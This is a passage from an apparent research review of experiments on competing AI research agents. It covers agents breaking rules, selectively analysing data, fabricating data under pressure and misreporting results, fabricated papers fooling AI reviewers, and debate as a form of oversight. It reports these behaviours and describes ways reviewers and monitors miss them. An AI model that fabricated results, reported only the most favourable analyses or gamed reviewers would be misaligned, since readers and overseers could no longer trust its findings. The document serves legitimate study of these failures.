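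Code review reduced the number of cheats that got through, but reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the ordinary tests.

### News about what happened to a peer

In the experiments by Vaid and by Hu and colleagues, an agent could see how its peers had cheated. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) told agents only what had happened to a peer. Twelve models acted as purchasing assistants for a company. A regulation favored suppliers with an environmental certificate, but those suppliers charged nearly twice as much as the others.

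When the agents also read that a peer company had been fined, compliance rose sharply in the models that were sensitive to enforcement. It rose from 8% to 92% in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% in Gemini 3 Flash. News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the drop was statistically significant in only two models, where it was 41 and 28 percentage points.

A peer's punishment therefore seems to discourage rule-breaking much more here than in Vaid's audit experiment, where 68% still copied the cheat. One likely reason is that Vaid's agents could also see the cheating code and had no honest way to pass. A purchasing agent already knows how to break the rule, so it learns only about the consequences from news about a peer.

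Okamoto and colleagues also found that mentioning a small fine that was unlikely to be enforced could make agents less compliant than mentioning no fine, apparently because they weighed the fine against the savings from breaking the rule. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance with a firmly worded rule fell from 100% to 34% when such a fine was mentioned. When an employee said that a purchase was urgent, compliance fell to 9% or below in all twelve models, at least where the rule was mildly worded and the fine small. A strict instruction to obey the law restored full compliance in only one of them. A laboratory racing a rival for priority puts its agents under the same kind of time pressure, although the experiments involved office purchases and never mentioned a competitor.

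### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write messages that win over an audience. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches, election messages or social media posts, based on real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles. Another language model played twenty simulated people, who chose the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained each message-writing model on its winning messages, and in one version also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

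The table gives the results for the version that used the comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether messages misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
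| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to remain truthful. The largest rise, which El and Zou report as 188.6%, was for Qwen on social media. Most of the other changes were small in absolute terms, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more readers.

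Some of the paper's headline figures also combine results that shouldn't be combined. It reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two results come from different training methods. It also pairs a gain in votes from Llama with a rise in election disinformation from Qwen.

The experiment can't separate the effects of competition from those of persuasion, because El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones and had no group trained to please the audience without having to beat another message. Qwen trained only on winning sales pitches improved its win rate by less than a tenth of a point, but its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.9% to 1.4%.

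El and Zou's experiment also differs greatly from research. The models ran no experiments and reported no findings, and the audience judged messages by their appeal and could not check them. The closest scientific equivalent would be training an agent on the decisions of reviewers who judge papers by appearances. The model by You and colleagues predicts that authors facing such reviewers will put their effort into looking good, and El and Zou's results are at least consistent with that.

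### Telling agents that only one can win

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of rivalry. Four leading models of the time answered questions together over several rounds. In the ordinary version they only debated, while in the competitive version the models were also told that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner, and that the loser would be removed from the platform.

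On difficult search questions with a known answer, accuracy fell slightly, from 0.24 to 0.20. Accuracy fell much more on open-ended questions that called for a research proposal. Ma and colleagues checked the factual claims in these answers against web searches and scored each claim 0 if false, 0.5 if partly true and 1 if true. The average score fell from 0.28 to 0.10. The competing agents also exaggerated the merits of their own proposals more and used more alarmist language.

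A neutral judge that commented on every proposal after each round raised the score for factual claims back to 0.21, but accuracy on the search questions fell further, to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the agents converge too early. The agents also voted on which proposal was worst. The votes roughly followed the models' general ability, but as the rounds went on, agents increasingly criticized opponents to protect themselves. A system that relies on rivals to review each other's research might have the same problem.

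This is evidence that the language of rivalry can make agents' answers less accurate, particularly where nobody can check them against a known answer. But the instructions added both a rival to beat and a threat of removal, and the threat of removal for a poor answer might have led agents to exaggerate just as much on its own. Real laboratories also rarely give their agents such dramatic instructions.

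Rivalry doesn't always reward bad behavior. In a tournament in *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents chose content to post on Reddit forums and could see each other's scores. The top finishers were the agents that chose harmful content least often, and nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful choices. Agents chose harmful content 63% of the time after a post was removed and 35% of the time after a clean round, but this may only be because the agents most inclined to post it had the most posts removed.

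### The missing experiment

None of these experiments randomly assigns research agents to compete or not and then measures how many of their findings are true. Vaid randomized what agents saw, but the agents had nothing to compete for. Ma and colleagues randomized the use of competitive language, but their agents only debated answers.

Other projects have parts of what is needed. Oyama and colleagues proposed a testbed for comparing reward rules among competing agents but reported no results from it. In *Science Utopia?*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated whole academic communities and compared matched versions with different publication and funding rules. When each project could submit twice as many papers, the number accepted rose by 63–69% in simulations with only university researchers, but fewer researchers stayed active in the long run. The agents submitted existing papers by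 real scientists instead of doing research, so the simulation can't show whether a rule makes findings more or less reliable.

In *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026), about 10,000 agents carry out real research in laboratories that compete for limited computing grants. Some agents are assigned to try to refute others' results, and laboratories don't lose funding for negative results. Asaria and colleagues say they haven't yet compared this arrangement with an unorganized swarm or a central planner on the same computing budget. Even that comparison would change the whole organization at once, so it wouldn't isolate the effect of rivalry.

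A suitable experiment wouldn't have to be large. Agents could analyze datasets in which the experimenter had planted some known effects. In half of the groups, chosen at random, the first agent to report an effect would get all the credit, while in the other half every correct report would get credit. Both halves would have the same computing budget. If the findings were independent, about 190 positive findings in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in PPV from 0.64 to 0.50. More would be needed because copies of one model share errors, but Vaid's experiments used more than 20,000 agents.

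## Experiments on selective analysis and reporting by agents

The cheating agents in Vaid's experiments broke a rule that someone could check. A research agent can also mislead people without breaking any rule, by reporting selectively from many reasonable analyses of the same data. Experiments on this behavior vary what an agent believes, what it is told to find, or how strongly it is pressed to finish. They don't make agents compete, but competition could plausibly act through any of these factors.

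### Why one dataset supports many analyses

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether immigration weakens public support for the welfare state. The International Social Survey Programme has asked roughly 150,000 people in 46 countries whether the government should provide jobs, health care, housing and other help. The researcher has to decide which answers to use as the outcome, whether to measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad (the stock) or by recent arrivals (the flow), which countries and years to include, and which other variables to control for. Six outcomes, two measures of immigration, three sets of countries, three sets of years and four sets of control variables make 432 possible analyses before the researcher has chosen a statistical model, and a competent statistician could defend many of them.

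This freedom, called analytic flexibility, can change a study's result. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that 73 human teams tested the immigration hypothesis on the same data and got estimates ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. In another project, 29 teams examined whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, and 20 found significant evidence of bias while nine did not. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) attributes such disagreements to reasonable decisions that add up, not to mistakes or lack of expertise.

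Flexibility in analysis does little harm when readers can see the whole range of results, but it gives anyone who reports selectively many results to choose from. *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (2020) explains that the usual threshold for significance is valid only if nobody has picked the best of several tests. Reanalyzing a dataset requires only labor, which agents make very cheap.

### Agents with opposite beliefs

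In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs and had them analyze the same data. They used four disputed questions: how immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, 20 agents held one belief and 20 held the opposing one. The agents ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Sonnet 4.6 model.

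Each agent worked through ten rounds. In every round it fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results so far and planned the next ten. After the last round, it chose one of the 100 models as its main finding. The instructions asked for a rigorous analysis but not for any particular result.

On immigration, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 human teams whose members had stated their views beforehand. The estimates of pro- and anti-immigration human researchers differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap before rounding. An estimate counts as statistically significant when its z-score, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, is beyond about 2 in either direction. The z-scores of the two groups of agents differed by 5.7,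 while those of the two groups of humans differed by only 0.6.

Miao and colleagues then reshuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real connection with attitudes to welfare. Agents with opposite beliefs still reached opposite conclusions, with a gap of 0.8 points. Both groups analyzed the same reshuffled data, so the gap came from the agents' choices and not from chance patterns in the data.

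Agents' findings also lined up with their beliefs on the other three questions. On the immigration question, similar gaps appeared when the experimenters switched to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and when they fixed in advance the exact quantity every agent had to estimate.

### Exploring and then selecting

Because the agents logged every model, Miao and colleagues could see when the two sides' results diverged. In the first round, their average results were nearly identical on all four questions. The gap widened from round to round as the agents explored different kinds of analysis, and widened again when they selected their main finding. Both steps contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

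The choice of immigration measure shows how exploration works. Models that used the stock of immigrants mostly estimated negative effects on welfare support, while models that used the flow tended to estimate positive ones. Pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using flows as anti-immigration agents, and lower odds of using stocks.

The agents also held unwelcome results to a higher standard. After similar simple models gave negative estimates, an anti-immigration agent noted that more immigration went with less support for welfare. A pro-immigration agent attributed the same pattern to differences between countries and decided to adjust for them. That adjustment is respectable, and on average it made positive results less likely. The agent apparently didn't know in advance which choices would help its side, which fits the absence of a gap in the first round. It could still favor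 its side by continuing to look when it disliked the answer.

This behavior is difficult to forbid because every step has a sensible justification. A good analyst also adjusts for differences between countries, but the bias comes from adjusting only when the first result is unwelcome.

### What reviewers could detect

An AI reviewer that used a different company's model from the analysts checked all 160 main findings for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 (86%), and Miao and colleagues based their results on those. People with doctoral-level statistical training also reviewed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers per analysis, without knowing that agents had done the work. A majority of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40 (78%).

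The human reviewers often disagreed, and the AI reviewer's verdict matched their majority on only 28 of the 40. Some of the analyses behind the reported gaps may therefore contain errors that would lead most experts to reject them. But the AI reviewer's pass rates didn't differ significantly between opposing beliefs, so bad analysis on one side probably doesn't explain the gaps.

The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen model, about as detailed as a typical publication, but not the other 99 models. They could judge whether the analysis was defensible but could not tell how the agent had chosen it. Bertran and colleagues instead gave an AI auditor the full transcript of each run. The auditor rejected far more runs when the instructions encouraged a search for support (57% under the strongest such instructions, compared with 23% under neutral ones). However, their agents had more explicit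 instructions to misbehave, which also made the auditor's job easier.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a statistic that would expose this kind of selection. The m-value (for "multiverse") is the probability that an analysis path without major errors would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks what would happen with new data, whereas an m-value keeps the data fixed and asks what would happen with other analyses. For a reported result t:

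m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result of t or lower) and (share with a result of t or higher)

The factor of 2 allows for extreme results in either direction, as in an ordinary two-sided test.

Suppose agents produce 1,000 sound analyses of a dataset, and a researcher has reported a z-score of −3. The p-value is about 0.003, which looks like strong evidence. If only 20 of the 1,000 analyses give −3 or lower, the m-value is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, and few other analysts would have found the researcher's result. If 300 do, the m-value is 2 × 0.30 = 0.60, and the result is fairly typical.

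To estimate m-values for the immigration question, Miao and colleagues pooled the models fitted by pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral agents, and kept the 4,392 that passed review. Each agent took about 15 minutes to fit its 100 models and cost $1.68, so the whole collection cost about $100. The middle 95% of z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support either a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one.

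The 42 human teams had reported 897 models. If these were typical of the agents' collection, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Significant results tend to lie in the tails anyway, so it is fairer to compare only significant results. Among these, 40% of the human teams' models and 17% of the agents' models had an m-value below 0.05.

Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial selective reporting by the human teams, but it could also mean that people and agents analyze data differently. About a fifth of the human models belonged to families of methods that the agents never used. An expert who alone notices a flaw in the standard approach would also get a low m-value. A finding with a high m-value can still be false, because most of the analyses may share the same mistake. Rebuilding the collection with Codex changed the human models' m-values only a little, which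 suggests that the choice of agent matters little, but both agents could still share errors. The m-value is probably most useful as a reason to ask how someone arrived at a result.

### Belief alone doesn't always matter

Two other experiments found that a stated belief had much less effect. Alizadeh and colleagues used the same immigration data with newer models, running Claude Code and Codex 20 times each under each set of instructions. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies altered some of their methods but hardly changed their average estimates. Human teams with anti-immigration views had reported somewhat more negative estimates than neutral teams. Bertran and colleagues ran nearly 5,000 analyses on three datasets and found only a modest difference between agents told that a hypothesis was plausible and agents told it was implausible.

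Differences in design may explain this. Miao and colleagues told agents to approach the analysis from their own perspective and reminded them before every round. They also required 100 models and a single main finding, so agents had to choose among many results. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models an agent ran, so their estimates would miss selection of a headline result, although the agents' written verdicts didn't change much either. They also compared believers with neutral agents, not with agents holding the opposite belief. Nobody has varied these features one at a time. The 72% figure is therefore better evidence of how a belief can affect an agent that tries many models than of its usual effect.

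### Asking for a favored result

Explicit requests had larger effects, at least on some agents. Alizadeh and colleagues also told agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis. The table shows how many of the 20 runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

| Agent | Neutral instructions | Stated belief | Request for supporting results |
|---|---|---|---|
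| Claude Code | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Codex | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Claude Code's support for the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, reversing its usual conclusion, but the estimates in its reports changed little. The share of its statistical models showing a significant negative effect rose only from 19% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Missing decision rules can't be the main cause of the change, although Alizadeh and colleagues attribute it mainly to them. Under neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, compared with 8 of 20 under the request for supporting results. Only 12 runs under that request lacked a rule, but 18 declared support, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule did too. Writing down a rule evidently does little good if the agent can choose a lenient one or ignore it.

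A shift this large would make a literature unreliable. In the earlier example with 1,000 hypotheses, honest testing gave a PPV of 0.64. Claude Code's change amounts to turning 16 of every 18 unsupportive verdicts into supportive ones. If true and false hypotheses were affected equally, the PPV would fall to about 0.11, barely above the prior of 0.10.

Bertran and colleagues found a similar effect with four other models. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed between agents told that it was implausible and agents strongly encouraged to search for support, by 34 percentage points on one dataset and by as much as 66 on another. The auditor removed many of the worst analyses, but the instructions still shifted the conclusions of the analyses that passed.

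Asher and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents four published political science datasets in which the original studies had found little or no effect, and applied increasing pressure to find a significant one. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary instructions and refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. When the experimenters presented the search for a significant result as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents complied and systematically tried alternative models. Their estimates grew most where the research design left the most room for choice.

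The agents seem to have recognized an improper request more by its wording than by what it would lead them to do. Refusing every request to run many models wouldn't be a good solution, because careful statisticians recommend running many to show how much the answer varies. The misconduct is reporting only the extreme end of the range, which a monitor can detect only by comparing the report with everything the agent ran.

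Pressure can also make a report too skeptical. Balani and Panda gave a language model written summaries of four kinds of result and varied the instructions, collecting 30 reports for each combination. When the instructions told the model to look only for weaknesses, another model judged that 29 of 30 reports wrongly cast doubt on a real, consistent effect. When the instructions urged it to look for any sign of significance in a study too small to settle the question, all 30 reports were wrong, but mostly because they called the result credible evidence of no effect, the opposite of what the instructions encouraged.

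Rewarding an agent for refuting a rival would be close to giving it the first of these instructions. TopCoder's contests deduct points for a failed challenge, and a contest between research agents would probably need a similar penalty to protect true findings.

### Pressure to finish

Other experiments put agents in situations where the honest response is to admit failure. For *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) built 33 research tasks that no agent could complete properly, for example because a data file contained column headings but no data. They tested seven models on each task. Human annotators found misconduct in 36 of the 231 runs, or 15.6%. Adding runs with flawed methods but no misconduct brought the total to 34.2%.

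Yang and colleagues used three tasks designed to tempt agents into reporting only their favorable measures of performance, and found no problem in any of the 21 runs. This doesn't contradict Miao and colleagues' result, since three tasks is a small sample and the agents had no belief to defend. Agents may have learned to avoid well-known forms of cherry-picking while remaining prone to subtler ones.

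The missing-data tasks tested the effect of pressure. The standard instructions forbade agents to stop, ask for help or report failure before finishing. Under these instructions, agents invented data without disclosing it in 13 of 63 runs (20.6%). When Yang and colleagues removed the pressure, the count fell to 2 of 63 (3.2%). The share of runs they list as completed with synthetic data stayed almost the same, at 57% with pressure and 56% without. Pressure therefore mainly affected whether agents disclosed what they had done. They also state that every model invented data in all the missing-data tasks, which doesn't fit these counts.

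*Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* introduces IntegrityBench, which covers a wider range of decisions. The benchmark has 36 paired tasks across three fields and four stages of research, with five levels of institutional pressure from implicit to explicit. At the highest pressure, 18 versions of leading models got roughly one in three integrity-critical decisions wrong. Explicit pressure led models to go along with misconduct, while subtler changes of context more often led them to refuse legitimate work. In the experiment by Asher and colleagues, a change of context instead got the agents to cooperate, so there may be no general rule about which kind of pressure is worse.

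Larger models and models with stronger reasoning didn't reliably do better on IntegrityBench. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to choose good methods from the integrity to follow them whatever the result. Better models are clearly better at choosing methods, but they may also be better at finding a respectable argument for whatever result their instructions favor.

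### From favored results to competition

These experiments measure the effects of a belief, an instruction from someone in authority, or pressure to finish. Applying their results to competition requires further assumptions. The least controversial is that competitors want a particular kind of result, which is usually true in a priority race because a null result brings little credit. Another is that this preference affects the analysis. An operator might write it into the agents' instructions, or training might reward agents whose papers get accepted. It is unknown whether agents trained that way would search as selectively as agents given a belief.

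An operator can also select among analyses, even if the agents are unbiased. In Miao and colleagues' collection, about one sound analysis in 40 gave a z-score above 2.9. An operator who wanted strong evidence that immigration increases support for welfare could expect to find such an analysis after spending about a dollar, and could then publish only that analysis. This assumes only that competition tempts operators to select.

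The effect of competition also depends on whether the competitors want the same result. Miao and colleagues' two groups resemble rival schools of thought. If both publish, readers can see that they disagree and have reason to distrust each of them, which partly exposes the bias. In a priority race, everyone hopes to be first to report the same positive finding. Selective analysis then biases all the reports in the same direction, and readers may mistake agreement caused by shared incentives for independent confirmation.

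Of the three, pressure to finish is the closest to what a race would add, since a laboratory that fears losing has a strong reason to tell its agents not to stop. But Yang and colleagues' instructions included no deadline or mention of a rival. A rival might also have a reason to check whether the data existed.

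## Tests of whether AI critics catch unreliable research

Rivals who check each other's work make it more reliable only if they can tell good research from bad and their verdicts have some effect. Most tests of AI critics use AI reviewers that gain nothing from finding an error, so these tests measure how well a critic can spot bad research but not how hard a rival would try to find it.

### Fabricated papers that pass review

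In *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang, Feng and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 write complete AI research papers without running any experiments. The model invented data, drew figures from it and used one or all of five tricks to make each paper persuasive. Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed each paper from the manuscript alone.

Jiang and colleagues set the passing score by having the same reviewers score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. A cutoff of 7 for the average score came closest to reproducing the conference's acceptance rate of 32%. They also tried a lower cutoff of 6.67, above which a real paper had at least an even chance of being accepted by the human reviewers.

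| Trick | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | Papers where a reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim extraordinary gains | 67% | 82% | 40% |
| Compare only with convenient rivals | 32% | 49% | 35% |
| Add impressive statistics | 54% | 70% | 32% |
| Polish the presentation | 44% | 59% | 31% |
| Hide a gap in a proof | 35% | 54% | 34% |
| All five | 52% | 69% | 52% |

Even at the stricter threshold, every kind of fabricated paper was accepted at least as often as the real submissions, and the most successful kind was accepted twice as often. If one submission in ten were a fabrication claiming extraordinary gains, and the reviewers accepted 32% of the rest, nearly one in five accepted papers would be fabricated, compared with about one in ten if papers were accepted by lottery.

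The reviewer o3 gave a passing score to between 26% and 52% of the papers whose integrity it had questioned, depending on the trick used. The other two reviewers questioned the integrity of at most about 8% of papers of any kind.

Telling AI reviewers to look for fabrication while reviewing didn't help much when Jiang and colleagues tested it on 50 fabricated papers mixed with 50 real ones. The share of papers that drew at least one concern rose from 57% to 86%, but acceptances at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. Some of the extra acceptances may have gone to real papers. When the only task was to detect fabrication, o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated papers but also 84% of the real ones, so an editor could learn very little from its flags.

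These reviewers are now old models, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But GPT-5 had no information about the reviewers and got no feedback from them. An agent trained on acceptances would probably learn which tricks work best.

### Opening the files behind the paper

A manuscript with invented numbers can be internally consistent, so a more capable critic won't necessarily catch them by reading it. Artifact-aware review gives the critic the code, logs and data along with the manuscript.

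Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, tried both kinds of review on 117 papers written by three coding agents. Each agent wrote three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, choosing its own ideas and running its own experiments. The agents were Claude Code with Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code with K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The papers cost about $9 each.

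The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automatic reviewer that reads only the manuscript, gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as its estimated average for human submissions to ICLR 2025 (5.42). But this reviewer barely separates good papers from bad. On real submissions, its scores for accepted and rejected papers differed by only 0.25 points on average, while human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52. Judging by the text of its reviews, it would have accepted 52% of the papers the conference rejected.

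Each of the three agents then reviewed all 117 papers with access to the files. Average scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.86 for Kimi Code and 0.42 for Codex. Access to the files may not explain the whole drop, because the two review systems also differed in design and instructions. Zhang and colleagues inspected every paper and its files themselves and found none that would meet the standard of a top conference.

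| Problem found by human inspection | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper doesn't match the results or code | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Fabricated or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Experiments too small or narrow | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing or changed | 21% | 18% | 33% |

Kimi Code sometimes reported comparisons it had never run. Claude Code occasionally made up results when an experiment failed. Codex rarely did either, but often presented its work as a pilot study with little evidence. A critic that only compares numbers with logs would therefore miss Codex's main weakness.

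The artifact-aware reviewers still gave Claude Code a slightly higher average score than Codex (4.60 against 4.51), although Claude Code's papers were six times as likely to misreport what the agent had done. They rated Codex higher on integrity but Claude Code higher on novelty and significance. As in *BadScientist*, a reviewer could spot a serious problem without lowering the overall score enough to matter.

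A newer test of nine other agents found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). Only three of the agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review.

### The same critic with and without the logs

A cleaner comparison comes from Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They studied two systems that automate research from idea to paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and looked for four flaws:

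- choosing easy benchmarks, which are the standard tests used to compare methods;
- letting test data leak into training;
- choosing a flattering measure of performance;
- running many experiments and reporting the one with the best test result.

To rule out memorized answers, Luo and colleagues invented a task in which a program has to learn a hidden rule about strings of colored shapes. They then gave some of the test data wrong labels, so that a program could score only about 70% or 80% without cheating. The AI Scientist v2 reported a perfect score in three of its 20 runs. It had replaced the dataset with a smaller or invented one, rather than looking at the test answers, and its papers didn't always mention the replacement.

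The last flaw was in how both systems choose which experiment to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments and swapped their test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen that experiment before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Researchers are normally not supposed to use test scores to choose experiments, because the winning score will then partly reflect luck.

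Luo and colleagues next asked an AI critic, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect the flaws. For each flaw, the critic judged 200 projects, half of which had the flaw, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Flaw | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Flattering measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
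| Selection by test result | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

When the critic saw only the paper, it did about as well as chance. Adding the logs and code made it useful but not reliable, since it missed 22% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. Luo and colleagues had planted some of the flaws by hand, particularly the leaked data, and an agent trying to hide a flaw might leave fewer traces.

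The reviewer in Vaid's experiments approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but it had an easier task because each cheat was fully visible in a short program.

### Good criticism that authors don't use

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked at what agents do with criticism. For each of two unpublished conference papers, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the paper's central question, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing for experiments. The original authors graded the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

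During the work, the agents could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a subagent that saw only the finished PDF. The subagent never recommended acceptance, and it made many of the objections that human experts later raised. For example, both the subagent and a human reviewer of one paper complained that the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. But the AI reviews listed such serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and didn't redesign their studies.

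The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient critic, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. It recommended accepting early drafts while the other reviewers were much more negative, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

An agent that consults several critics and quotes only the most favorable one is reporting selectively, just as if it had run several experiments and reported only the best. If three critics each wrongly approved 52% of bad papers, and their mistakes were independent, at least one would approve a given bad paper 89% of the time. Competition for acceptance would give authors a reason to quote critics selectively on purpose.

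Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the harsh reviewers could tell good papers from bad or would have rejected any paper. The human graders also knew that an AI had written the papers. Buntz (2026) adds in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* that members of the core team are publicly associated with the view that AI won't soon start rapidly improving itself. But the failures weren't limited to one model, since a run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all of them too.

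### Critics that find errors that aren't there

In November 2026, a widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in detailed checks of 659 published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports what happened when Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at a few of the errors.

In the first critique, the AI accused a 2015 paper of overstating how well its galaxy simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but backed by evidence, and that the AI's correction relied too heavily on one calibration that astronomers generally avoid using alone. Torrey had no obvious reason to defend the paper, having coauthored work that criticized the same claim.

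A few examples aren't enough to establish how many of the 872 errors are real, but they show that the burden of a false alarm falls on experts. The critic produced its list with little effort, and an expert had to spend time on each item. A penalty for false accusations, like the one in TopCoder's contests, would shift some of that burden back to the critic.

### Debate before a judge

Debate is meant to use competition between AI systems to check their answers. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. The systems take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. Training rewards only the winner, so one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss.

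The proposal relies on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. If a claim depends on 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who can't check them all may still be able to check the one that the opponent points to. In the idealized theory, a judge with limited computing power can settle much harder problems by watching two perfect debaters than by reading a single proof.

For a first test, Irving and colleagues used a weak image classifier as the judge. It had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them, each trying to win.

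Tests with language models followed in 2024. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotes were genuine. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Language models acting as judges answered 76% correctly after a debate, compared with 48% without one. Making the debaters more persuasive, for example by picking the most convincing of several draft arguments, also made the judges more accurate, which is consistent with the truth being easier to defend.

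Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, found a limit to this. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, as in mathematics and logic questions, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. This is consistent with the results on artifact-aware review. In both cases, a critic helps mostly by showing someone evidence they would not otherwise have seen.

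The rules of a debate strongly affect its results. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, telling agents that the loser would be removed made their factual claims less accurate. Other designs try to reward finding errors rather than winning. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) uses debate to find errors in a model's answer, and tells the debaters to accept each other's valid points. Its judge gives priority to verified quotes and to tests that would settle the question. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), the adversarial instructions tell agents to attack their own positions as well as their opponents', and to agree only if convinced. *Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026), which applies discussion among agents to paper reviews, likewise notes that the benefits of debate depend heavily on how the agents interact.

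A dishonest debater could also make an argument so long and tangled that the honest debater knows it is wrong but can't find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a version of debate that prevents this under certain mathematical assumptions, but it is unclear whether real research arguments satisfy them. The 2018 and 2024 experiments also used questions with known answers, so the judge's decisions could be checked, which isn't possible in the same way for a new scientific claim.

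### A tournament of ideas

Google's AI co-scientist uses rivalry earlier in the research process, to decide which hypotheses deserve a test. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Towards an AI Co-Scientist*. Some agents propose hypotheses and others review them. A ranking agent then compares hypotheses in pairs, staging a longer simulated debate for the top contenders, and updates their Elo ratings, which work as they do in chess. With ratings A and B, the first hypothesis should win with probability

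1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. If the higher-rated hypothesis loses, its rating falls by more than it would have risen with a win. Other agents refine and combine the leading hypotheses, and the new versions enter the tournament.

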